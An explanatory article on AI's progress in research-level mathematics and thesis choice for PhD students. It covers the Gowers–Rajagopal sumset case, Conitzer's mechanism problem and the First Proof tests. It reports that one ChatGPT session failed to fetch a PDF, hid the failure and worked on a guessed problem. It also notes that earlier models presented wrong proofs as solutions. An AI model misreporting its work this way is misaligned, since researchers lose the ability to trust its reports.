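# Can AI solve research-level mathematics, and how should PhD students choose projects now?

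## What is a research-level problem, and how does a mathematics PhD work?

Mathematical research means finding new mathematical facts and proving them. For most of its history people did this alone or in small groups, and from the 1970s computers sometimes helped with checks too long to do by hand. Since mid-2025 language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer prompts in words, formulas or code) have been doing some of this work too, and in 2026 they settled problems that had been open for decades. A PhD in mathematics is the usual training for a research career, and students earn one by proving something new. What AI can prove therefore matters to anyone choosing a thesis topic or deciding whether to start a PhD.

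### Proofs, conjectures and counterexamples

A conjecture is a guess precise enough to be either true or false. One false example is that adding three different whole numbers in pairs, where a number can also pair with itself, always gives exactly five different totals. This holds for 1, 2 and 3, which give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and for 10, 20 and 30, which give 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. But 1, 2 and 4 give six totals, which are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. A single case that disproves a general claim, as this one does, is called a counterexample.

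A weaker claim survives, namely that three different numbers never give *fewer* than five totals. Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many triples to test. A proof can. Call the numbers a, b and c, from smallest to largest. Then

a + a < a + b < a + c < b + c < c + c

and since each of these totals is bigger than the one before, all five are different. That one line covers every triple there is, which is the difference between a proof and a very large pile of evidence.

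An open problem is a precisely stated question to which nobody has published an answer. For example, if you take a set of three whole numbers and list every sum of three of them, allowing repeats, you can get seven, nine or ten different totals, but never eight. The general question is which counts are possible for a set of any size and sums with any number of terms. As of May 2026, nobody had a complete answer, although a student, Isaac Rajagopal, had found one for all sufficiently large sets, according to the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026).

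### How research differs from a contest

AI has more or less mastered the best-known mathematics contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six very hard problems each year for school students from around the world. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal mark, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. In July 2025 a newer Google model earned 35 points, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours, and the Olympiad's own graders marked its answers (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI announced the same score that month, graded by former medallists. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu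 announced perfect scores for their AI systems, which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched, according to an agency report in GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

A perfect contest score still leaves a lot open about research, because somebody has already solved every contest problem with methods that a well-prepared teenager could know. The Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu compares contests to chess. The syllabus is fixed and there is a large archive of old problems to practise on. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a research problem may have no solution, or none within reach of existing methods. For a few questions, mathematicians have shown that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute the statement. A trick that solved one research problem often fails on the next. Proofs can run to hundreds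 of pages, and one wrong step early on invalidates everything that depends on it. Published papers are also a poor guide to how anyone found a proof, since they leave out the attempts that failed.

Nobody knows in advance whether the question is a good one, either. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu, a mathematics student, recalls trying at 13 to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, a problem that had defeated professionals for well over a century. Panidapu writes that it takes years to develop a feel for which questions are hopeless, which are dull and which might be solvable. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), in which eleven mathematicians set AI systems a test in February 2026, argues that most of the important parts of modern research consist of working out what the question is and building a framework in which someone can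 answer it. For example, before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new account of how such objects change. The proof is the final and best specified stage, which also makes it the easiest to test, as the paper concedes about its own experiment.

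A research-level problem is a question that comes up in a mathematician's own work and whose answer would be publishable, at least as part of a paper. These problems vary widely in size. Abouzaid and colleagues' ten test questions were mostly lemmas, or intermediate steps toward a larger theorem, each with a proof of about five pages or less. A larger example is a question Yurii Nesterov raised in 1983, which asks whether a method for finding the minimum of a function always settles down or can overshoot forever. It stayed open for 42 years, until Ernest Ryu of UCLA, working back and forth with ChatGPT, proved in late 2025 that the method does settle down. Ryu thought the result good enough for a top journal in the field, and told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that perhaps ten people he knew would very much appreciate a solution. Most thesis problems are probably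 about that size or smaller. Hardly any student works directly on something like the Riemann hypothesis, the famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

### What happens when someone gives AI a problem

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Given a problem, it writes out its working at length and then an answer. Other software can search the literature or run programs at the model's request and add the results to the text it is continuing. A model that works through many steps by itself in this way is an agent, and several agents can work as a team. In Rethlas, an open-source system that Liu describes, one agent writes a candidate proof as a chain of lemmas. A second agent, which sees the proof but not the working behind it, looks for errors and gaps. The first agent revises the proof, and the process repeats until the second finds no more problems.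 Larger teams imitate a research group, with many agents trying different approaches and sharing a store of facts that have already passed a check.

The loop can make a difference. On one algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, reached a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu advocates for such systems and chose the examples, so they show that the loop can help, but not how often.

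A checking agent is still a language model, though, and it can miss a mistake. Lean, a programming language, removes most of this risk. A person or an AI system can write out a proof in Lean in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. Rewriting an ordinary proof in this form is called formalisation. If the check succeeds, the theorem *as stated* follows from the axioms of mathematics.

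Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as stated, which may not be the theorem someone meant. Suppose someone formalises the claim about three numbers and mistakenly types the condition as a < b < c < a. No numbers satisfy that condition, so any conclusion follows from it, and Lean will accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, even if nobody reads the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate, trusted file and that a tool then confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

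The checker is also software, so it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean displaying its check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it. Anyone can recheck an old proof on a corrected version, but that won't help if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended.

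### The doctorate

The 921 people who received an American doctorate in mathematics in 2024 took a median of 5.8 years from the start of the programme and had a median age of 29 when they finished, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients*. In much of Europe three to four years is more usual, partly because students tend to arrive with a master's degree and start their thesis sooner. Gowers, who has taught for decades in Britain, estimated in May 2026 that a student starting in the next academic year would finish in 2029 at the earliest.

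Mathematics PhD students spend their first years mostly reading. The Harvard Department of Mathematics' *Guide to Graduate Studies* describes a student who first acquires a broad knowledge of mathematics, then learns one specialised field up to the point of current thinking, and only then makes an original contribution. Harvard students must pass an examination across six areas, from algebra to real analysis, before the end of their second year. Brown University relies on courses instead of such an examination, but its timetable is much the same. The typical Brown student settles on a research area and a supervisor (advisor) by about the beginning of the third year, according to the Department of Mathematics' *PhD Program Description*. Whether students should still spend that long preparing before they work on a new problem is now an open question.

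The student then needs a first problem, which normally comes from the supervisor. Panidapu describes the routine as a student sees it: ask a kind mathematician for a question that looks solvable but that they haven't got round to, read a lot, fail a lot, eventually solve it or some variant of it, have someone check the solution, and write it up with a good deal of help. Gowers calls a suitable question "gentle". In his own field, combinatorics, a good source has been papers that introduce some new quantity and then list questions about it. Such a paper lists too many questions for its authors to spend a week on each, so some are likely to be fairly easy, and a beginner who solves one has solved a problem that was officially open. This is very good for morale, and it teaches the student how research feels before much depends on the results.

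Later problems are harder, and together the results make up the thesis. The standard for a thesis varies more than outsiders might think. According to Harvard's guide, dissertations range from hard exercises to highly original advances, and many good research mathematicians begin very slowly, with a thesis and first few papers that may be of only minor interest. The guide also says that "there is no technique for teaching students to have ideas."

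After the thesis, anyone aiming for a university career usually takes a postdoc, a temporary research job of two or three years, and often a second one, before competing for a permanent post. At each stage, hiring committees judge candidates mainly on their papers. A friend of Panidapu's says "theorems are currency". Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, describe the profession as having an "ownership culture" built around publication records and who proved a result first, and they want hiring committees to stop treating papers alone as decisive. Howlett (2026) observes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that until a few months before the summer of 2026, a result on the scale of that summer's AI breakthroughs would have been enough to win a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job.

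A student who starts a mathematics PhD in September 2027 and takes the American median time would choose a thesis area around the autumn of 2029 and finish in the summer of 2033.

### From the Olympiad to December 2026

AI runs on a much faster clock, and impressions of it go stale within months. Early in 2026 Terence Tao, perhaps the most prominent mathematician to work closely with these systems, compared them in Quanta Magazine to jumping robots that could sometimes get up a six-foot wall but were nowhere near the Everests of mathematics. That was a reasonable thing to say then. The main steps since the Olympiad gold medals, most of them from Liu's chronology, are these:

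- July 2025: models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal scores at the Olympiad.
- January 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro proves several minor conjectures of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, a few of which turn out to have been solved already.
- February 2026: the best systems answer five or six of Abouzaid and colleagues' ten unpublished questions.
- May 2026: an OpenAI model disproves a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane.
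- July 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using Claude, finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials.
- August 2026: OpenAI releases solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs.
- October 2026: the best of five systems passes nine of ten new unpublished problems in the third round of the First Proof test, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).
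- November 2026: Alpöge, again working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis and publishes the proof in Lean.

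## Can a language model read a recent paper and extend it?

A language model can extend a recent paper, and the best-documented case is from May 2026. Timothy Gowers gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open questions from a paper that was only a few weeks old. He then published what he had asked the model, how long each answer took and the resulting manuscripts, and invited Isaac Rajagopal, the student whose work the model had extended, to explain and judge the mathematics. Half a year earlier, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) had reported that an older model could produce complete new proofs with an expert's guidance. Gowers gave almost no guidance, partly to see how far the model would get.

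### Nathanson's questions

The questions come from Melvyn Nathanson's *Diversity, equity, and inclusion for problems in additive number theory* (2026), the text of a talk. Nathanson argues that problems most of the field ignores deserve attention, because only time can show which ones matter. The questions were open, but probably few people had spent months on them.

They concern sums. If A is a set of whole numbers, its sumset, written A + A or 2A, contains every total of two elements of A, where an element may be paired with itself. The h-fold sumset, hA, contains every total of h elements, again with repeats allowed. If A is {0, 1, 3}, then 2A is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. Vertical bars stand for the number of elements in a set, so |2A| = 6. There are ten ways to choose three elements from A with repeats, but |3A| = 9 because 1 + 1 + 1 and 3 + 0 + 0 give the same total. Coincidences like this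 are central to the episode.

If A has k elements, 2A has at least 2k − 1 elements and at most k(k + 1)/2. Evenly spaced numbers give the minimum. The maximum needs a set in which no two pairs share a total, and mathematicians call that a Sidon set. Every size in between also occurs, as Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi remarked in 1983. For five numbers the possible sizes run from 9 to 15, and here is one set for each:

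| Set A | Number of totals in 2A |
|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | 9 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 5} | 10 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 6} | 11 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 7} | 12 |
| {0, 1, 2, 4, 9} | 13 |
| {0, 1, 2, 5, 11} | 14 |
| {0, 1, 4, 9, 11} | 15 |

None of these sets needs a number above 11. Nathanson wanted to know how large the numbers have to get as k grows, and had proved that the range from 0 to 2^k − 1 always has room for a set of every possible size. The top of that range is 31 for five elements, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. This bound is exponential, since each extra element roughly doubles it. Nathanson asked whether a polynomial bound, meaning one that grows like a fixed power of k, would be enough.

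### Seventeen minutes

ChatGPT ran for 17 minutes and 5 seconds and returned a construction in which the range grows only like k².

The range of a Sidon set of integers must grow at least quadratically with its number of elements. If a − b = c − d, then a + d = b + c, so a Sidon set can't contain the same difference twice. A Sidon set with k elements therefore has k(k − 1)/2 different positive differences, and the largest must be at least k(k − 1)/2. Ten elements have 45 differences, so their range is at least 45.

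The table shows roughly how the construction works. The first four rows use a run of consecutive numbers and one movable point, and moving that point changes the count by one at a time. Further down, more of the set is spread out, until the last row is a Sidon set. Nathanson's proof uses induction to build a set of k numbers from a smaller one. Gowers thinks, without having checked too carefully, that unravelling the induction gives the same ingredients, with powers of 2 as the Sidon set.

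Powers of 2 form a Sidon set, but they are more spread out than necessary. The first ten run from 1 to 512. The set {0, 1, 6, 10, 23, 26, 34, 41, 53, 55} also has ten elements but reaches only 55, and it is a Sidon set because its 45 pairwise differences are all distinct. Mathematicians have long known how to build Sidon sets this dense at every size, and ChatGPT replaced Nathanson's powers of 2 with one of them.

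Gowers guesses that Nathanson hadn't made the swap because it looks obvious only after someone has redescribed the induction as a Sidon set plus an evenly spaced run. Gowers says it is very hard to tell whether the model went through anything like that redescription.

Gowers asked the model to write up the result in the style of a preprint (a paper made public before a journal has reviewed it), which took another 2 minutes and 23 seconds. He then checked the argument himself. The model also easily handled a variant in which an element may not pair with itself. The result so far is neat but small, because the missing piece was already in the textbooks and the remaining work was to connect it to the problem.

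### Sums of more than two numbers

Gowers then asked about general h, with much less hope. N(h, k) is the smallest N such that every possible size of hA, for a k-element set A, occurs for some such A contained in {0, 1, …, N}. Nathanson and Noah Kravitz had an upper bound of the form 4(ch)^(k−1), where c is a small constant, so each extra element of A multiplies the bound by ch. Nathanson's paper listed improving this bound as a problem.

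When h is three or more, some sizes between the minimum and the maximum never occur, like the missing eight in the earlier example of three-term sums. Rajagopal had already worked out which sizes are possible for large sets in *Possible Sizes of Sumsets* (2025), a paper from a summer research programme for undergraduates. The difficulty, Rajagopal later told Gowers, is that the sets that achieve those sizes are complicated, and necessarily get more so as h grows. Gowers had supposed that the obstacle was the missing sizes, because it seems hard to build small sets that achieve every possible size without knowing which sizes are possible. Gowers mentions this misunderstanding as evidence of having contributed no mathematics.

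What was left for the model was to take Rajagopal's sets and shrink the numbers in them. It went like this:

| Gowers's request | Running time | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the bound for general h | 16 min 41 s | A bound exponential in k^α, for any α above ½ |
| Write it up as a preprint | 47 min 39 s | A manuscript that Rajagopal thought looked correct |
| Try for a polynomial bound | 13 min 33 s | A hopeful outline, with a couple of technical statements unchecked |
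| Check those statements | 9 min 12 s | The checks |
| Write this up too | 31 min 40 s | A proof that Rajagopal called almost certainly correct |

The total is just under two hours, and two thirds of that went on writing up.

The earlier of the two improvements reduces the growth from exponential in k to exponential in something close to the square root of k. If k is 10,000, then 2^k has over 3,000 digits and 2^√k has 31. Despite the size of this drop, Rajagopal calls the step a routine modification. Rajagopal's sets contain pieces whose elements grow exponentially, and the published proof lets these pieces have up to about k^0.9 elements. The 0.9 was an arbitrary choice, and any exponent above one half works. A smaller exponent gives shorter pieces, whose largest elements are smaller, and this is probably where the square root comes from.

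Getting down to a polynomial needed a new idea.

### How the new idea works

Rajagopal builds each set from several pieces, placed so that totals from different pieces never coincide by accident. The number of distinct totals for the whole set then follows from the numbers for the pieces. For example, two pieces A and B give |2A| + |A| × |B| + |2B| distinct two-term totals, where |2A| and |2B| are the numbers of distinct two-term totals within A and within B.

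The sizes of the pieces are adjustable parameters. Moving one element into the finest piece lowers the number of h-term totals by exactly one, and adjusting the other parameters changes the count in larger steps. If each parameter's full range covers at least one step of the next coarser parameter, then together they reach every count. Rajagopal's construction has 2h − 2 parameters, or six when h is four. It couldn't use many fewer, because there are on the order of k^h counts to reach and each needs a different set.

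Most of these dials are geometric series, in which each number is a fixed multiple, m, of the one before. Take m = 4 and the set

S = {0, 1, 4, 16, 64}

There are 70 ways to choose four elements of S with repeats. Three pairs of choices collide:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0
4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0
16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64 + 0 + 0 + 0

So |4S| = 70 − 3 = 67. Totals of three or fewer elements never collide, and for totals of four, each extra element of S causes one more collision. This makes S useful for controlling the number of distinct totals, but each extra element is four times the last, so the numbers in a long series are enormous.

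Rajagopal asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether some other sets have similar counts but contain only numbers of polynomial size. Rajagopal had no idea whether this was possible or how to begin.

The model's answer, again for m = 4, looks like this. Start with a few numbers that have nothing to do with one another, say 1 and 100. Add four times each of them, and zero:

G = {0, 1, 100, 4, 400}

There are again 70 choices of four elements, but this time two pairs of choices have the same sum, because 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 and 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 400 + 0 + 0 + 0. No other pairs do, since the 1s and 4s in a sum of four elements add up to at most 16 and so can't affect the hundreds. So |4G| = 70 − 2 = 68.

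S gets its collisions from a chain of multiplications, 1 to 4 to 16 to 64, so its elements must grow exponentially. G gets them from separate multiplications, 1 to 4 and 100 to 400, so the growth doesn't compound. A geometric series with ℓ elements has ℓ − 2 collisions of this kind, and the set that imitates it has (ℓ − 1)/2, about half as many, which is still enough for the dials to overlap. Rajagopal describes the new sets as "half a geometric series squeezed into a polynomial interval".

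In this tiny example the imitation is worse, because its largest number is 400 and the largest in S is 64. The imitation has smaller numbers only when the sets are large, and this depends on finding many starting numbers within a modest range such that no two different selections of up to h² of them, repeats allowed, have the same total. Sets with this property are called dissociated, and constructions of them from finite fields go back to 1938 and 1963. With the 1963 construction and h = 4, the largest number in a 101-element version of G has at most 30 digits, compared with 60 for a geometric series of the same size. With 201 elements, the figures are 35 and 120 digits.

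A companion family leaves out the zero. Its members have no collisions until five elements are added, as in 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 400 = 4 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100. The number of collisions then grows like the square of the set's size, so this family gives coarser control over that number. Once both families replace the geometric series in Rajagopal's paper, the rest of the proof is almost the same.

The model proved that the bound is polynomial, and Rajagopal then worked out an explicit version, N(h, k) ≤ k^(10h³) for large enough k. For h = 4 the exponent is 640. A simple count shows that the true exponent is at least about 4, and nobody knows where between 4 and 640 it lies. With an exponent of 640, the new bound beats the old exponential one only for sets of more than a thousand elements. But mathematicians care about the difference between polynomial and exponential growth for its own sake,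 and nobody had tried to make the exponent small.

### How good was it?

Rajagopal found the polynomial step quite impressive, and its use of dissociated sets ingenious and, to Rajagopal's knowledge, "completely original". Rajagopal would have been proud to reach the idea after a week or two of thought, and the model found and proved it in under an hour. This is one person's opinion, but Rajagopal had spent a summer on the problem and knew exactly which part was hard.

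The idea was original only in a limited sense. Dissociated sets are an old tool, and the new part seems to have been using them to mimic a geometric series. Gowers notes in the same post that when a model's argument looks clever, closer inspection often turns up precedents, and that much respectable human mathematics also combines known techniques.

Gowers judges the result to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He considers it a non-trivial extension of Rajagopal's ideas, but not an amazing result, because it relies so heavily on them. To find it, a student would have had to understand Rajagopal's paper, look for places where the argument was wasteful and get used to the algebraic techniques. Gowers doesn't say how long that would take, but weeks seems a fair guess, or perhaps months for a beginner. A supervisor might once have given this sort of problem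 to a new student.

### What the model started with

The headline of The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* (2026) adds "with zero human help". Gowers claims only that he himself made no mathematical contribution, which is true on the evidence of his post. Rajagopal did make one, by requesting polynomial-sized sets that behave like geometric series. This turned the vague goal "get a polynomial bound" into a specific and much smaller question, which Rajagopal was the person best placed to ask. The July 2026 version of Rajagopal's paper credits the result to the model "with light prompting" from both of them, which seems about right.

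It's hard to know how much that question helped, because nobody reran the experiment without it. The model's own output had included speculation about what a polynomial bound would need, so the model might have succeeded without the question, but finding the right sub-question is often most of the work in a proof.

Nathanson had also stated the problems precisely and had said in print that better bounds would be welcome. Rajagopal's framework had already established which sizes to aim for, how to combine the components, and why varying the parameters leaves no gaps. The model replaced two families of components and showed that the argument still worked. Rajagopal was also one of the very few people with a good reason to read the result closely. Gowers says that even the manuscript for the weaker bound would have been hard to follow without first reading Rajagopal's paper carefully, so he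 sent it to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Because the model's proof follows Rajagopal's so closely, Rajagopal could match the two section by section.

Most students' results don't have a reader like that. A wrong proof of the same length might have gone unread for months if the only expert on its topic had been busy.

The episode also covers only a small part of what is unknown about these sets. Rajagopal's description of the possible sizes holds once k is large enough, but the proof shows only that the threshold is at most 2^(20h²), which is 2^320 when h is four. Numerical experiments suggest that the description holds as soon as k is bigger than h, which Rajagopal's published paper leaves as a conjecture. The conjecture is a better test of new ideas than the bound was, because tightening the existing construction probably won't settle it.

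In *A problem on sumset sizes of sets of lattice points* (July 2026), Nathanson cited Gowers's post and asked again for the best N(h, k). He also asked a new question about sets of points on an n-dimensional grid, which have the same possible sumset sizes as sets of whole numbers. He wanted to know whether a grid whose side is the nth root of N(h, k) is always large enough to produce all those sizes. By September, *Iterated-sumset spectra* (Shin, 2026) had shown that the answer is no in every dimension from two upwards. Shin also showed that N(h, k) grows like h^(k−2) when k is fixed and h increases, which is the opposite case to the one ChatGPT worked on. A student who had taken up Nathanson's new question in July as a first project would have had about two months before Shin answered it.

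### The same model on two older problems

Gowers's story is tidy, as stories that get written up often are. For comparison, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tried the same model on two problems he had been advertising since 2015 and described the experience on a blog called AI fails.

One problem concerns mechanisms, which are rules for turning people's stated preferences into a group decision and a set of payments. In a budget-balanced mechanism, the payments cancel out, so no money enters or leaves the group. Conitzer wanted to know whether a computer can efficiently find the best budget-balanced mechanism that doesn't involve chance. The other problem is how to compute an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, in simple games between an attacker and a defender who have incomplete information. Conitzer had suggested both problems to various people over the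 years and never got a solution, but isn't sure how hard anyone tried.

*More on AI and math* describes a first attempt that began badly. The model failed to download the PDF describing the mechanism problem and didn't report the failure. Instead, it guessed at the problem and spent a long time on a different one, which Conitzer had already solved in an early paper. The model neither recognized this nor solved the problem. Conitzer takes some of the blame because he had told the model to triple-check its work before coming back.

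Once the model had the right problem, it made decent partial progress. Mostly it found cases where allowing fractions instead of whole numbers changes the best answer, a natural thing to look for in such problems, and it wrote code to try many examples. Conitzer compared the result to a week's work by a very competent PhD student five years ago. On the attacker-defender problem, the model also found some approaches and special cases but no solution. Conitzer was pleased that it didn't present a wrong proof as a solution, unlike earlier models, which tended to.

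Not long afterwards, Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague of Conitzer's, sent over a solution to the mechanism problem, which had resisted people for a decade. O'Donnell is a leading theoretical computer scientist but doesn't work in that area. He got the solution from the same model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on his first try, after it had run for nearly an hour. Until then, the results had suggested that a model could extend a new paper but would stall on a question that had been open that long.

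O'Donnell had advised the model only to start by trying to prove that the problem is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem has no efficient method that works in every case unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. NP-hardness was one of the two likely answers to the question, and O'Donnell felt that the model was probably better at proofs of that type.

This looks a lot like Rajagopal's question about geometric series. In both cases an expert supplied a sentence or two of direction, and the model did the technical work. But we are comparing one session of Conitzer's with one of O'Donnell's, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The hint may have made the difference, or O'Donnell may have been lucky. Somebody would have to run both prompts many times to find out. The two attempts do show that one failed session is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, even when the person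 prompting knows the problem better than anyone.

Checking was much harder than it had been for Gowers. The proof ran to more than seven pages, with a lot of new notation and little explanation of why anything should work. According to *Even more on AI and math*, Conitzer could not hold it all in mind despite being a specialist in the area. Conitzer and O'Donnell both asked the model to look for errors in the proof, partly by testing examples, and it found none. Conitzer suspected that the proof was correct but did not want to leave it there, and decided that proving the result from scratch would be easier than understanding the model's proof.

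Conitzer found a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. Knowing which way the answer went helped him, and perhaps so did some intuition he gained while struggling with the longer proof. The model then reviewed the new proof and made useful criticisms. The attacker-defender problem remained unsolved.

A question that had been open for about a decade now has two proofs, and the person who posed it could barely read the model's. Conitzer doubts that the shorter proof would have been possible without years spent proving related results, and wonders whether a younger Conitzer would have put in those years given the option of pressing a button and waiting an hour.

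## How do AI systems do on unpublished problems chosen by mathematicians?

Gowers and Conitzer each reported results on a few questions they picked, which show what a model can do but not how often it succeeds. Measuring that requires fixing a list of problems in advance, testing the model on all of them under the same conditions, and publishing every result. The solutions also can't be on the internet, because a model can reproduce a proof from its training data without the user noticing.

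Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue for controlled tests by listing five flaws in the usual evidence, four of them from a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao. Companies announce successes and not failures, so the public sees "a numerator without a denominator". They often don't report how many attempts or how much computing a result took, or how much a skilled user guided the model. It can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. And different models are rarely tested on the same problems, so nobody can compare them properly.

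A blind test uses problems whose solutions have never appeared anywhere. Mathematicians can supply results they have proved but not yet published, or questions nobody has answered. With unpublished results, the organisers know that a proof exists and roughly how long it is, so a failure is evidence about the model's ability. With unanswered questions, there is no solution to copy, but a model may fail because the problem is too hard for anyone or because what it asks for doesn't exist. First Proof uses unpublished results, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses unanswered questions.

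### February: encrypted answers and no referees

For First Proof's February test, the organisers posted ten questions from their own research with encrypted answers, and promised to release the answers on 13 February 2026, according to the announcement quoted in *Earned Democratization*. Anyone could try the questions before then, so entrants had about a week.

The organisers had already tried some public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The Sociable reports that these models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, and that two of the proofs passed expert review. The best outside entries got five or six problems right.

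It's hard to say how much of the credit for those five or six belongs to the AI systems, though. The entrants ran their own systems, nobody verified how much the systems had done alone, and mathematicians judged the answers informally on a discussion forum. OpenAI described its own entry as a run with "limited human supervision" in which staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls that a breach of the rules, and quotes Howlett's report that several other entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked. The rules did disallow mathematical help from people, but the organisers didn't enforce them. Even telling a model which of its earlier attempts looked promising takes mathematical judgement.

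One entry also shows that a confident answer was weak evidence of a correct one. *Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that claimed correct solutions to all ten questions. The system produced them in minutes, but checking a single one took the team hours, so they verified only the fourth. They argued that the other nine were probably also right because the system had reported failure on some famous open conjectures.

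The fourth question asks whether an inequality holds for a quantity computed from the gaps between a polynomial's roots. In the version that Meng and colleagues print, you take each root, multiply together 1/(this root − another root) for all the other roots, add up the results and square the total. For the roots 1 and 3 this gives

1/(1 − 3) + 1/(3 − 1) = −½ + ½ = 0

The same cancellation happens for every polynomial with two or more distinct roots, as the paper shows. The inequality divides by the quantity that cancels, so it is undefined for all of them. The system's counterexample is a polynomial with only one root, so there are no gaps between roots and the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 2. No mathematician would pose that as a research question, so the formula had almost certainly changed somewhere between the organisers' page and the model's answer. The team may have checked the answer without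 error, but it answered a different question from the one the organisers posed.

### June: thirty referees

The organisers found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS, and set up a nonprofit foundation to run the next round themselves. They turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models because they wanted to measure what the public could use. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) published the problems, answers, referees' reports and costs in *First Proof Second Batch*. According to Nature, this round was the first test to combine research-level questions, solutions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

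From March to May the organisers collected problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Each contributor wrote down beforehand what was new about the proof and how hard it had been to find, and agreed not to work for AI companies until the end of September. The organisers then gave the candidate problems to several models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5 weaker than the Pro model, with 30 minutes for each. They dropped one problem because it reduced at once to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the set is harder for AI than ten lemmas picked at random would have been.

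Between 28 May and 1 June the organisers ran four systems on machines they had rented. Each had 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work, as Rethlas does. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

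Thirty specialists refereed the solutions on 4 and 5 June, and the organisers settled the verdicts over the following days. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name so they didn't know which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Errors counted as minor if the referee would trust an expert to fix them without anyone checking the fix. A correct proof passed even if its writing and citations were bad.

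| System | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

The UCLA harness passed on the same five problems as ChatGPT by itself, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved two problems that no other system did, but submitted nothing on the lattice theory problem after a series of server errors at OpenAI. The organisers think it would have solved that one, since ChatGPT did by itself, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven". Timeouts apparently corrupted at least four of Momus's calls.

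The contributors' advance estimates allow a comparison that company announcements never do:

| Field | Contributors' account of the difficulty | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for a good student who knows an earlier paper; otherwise perhaps years | 3 of 4 |
| Discrete probability | Hard to judge, but "a nice note" | 1 of 4 |
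| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 |
| Combinatorial topology | Three or four hours | 4 of 4 |
| Tropical geometry | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | Not too long, once you know a recent trick | 3 of 4 |
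| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year student | 0 of 4 |

The time mathematicians spent on a problem was a poor guide to how well the systems would do on it. The lattice theory problem took two mathematicians months of serious work, but ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. No system got far with the metric geometry problem, which took one mathematician a few days' work in total.

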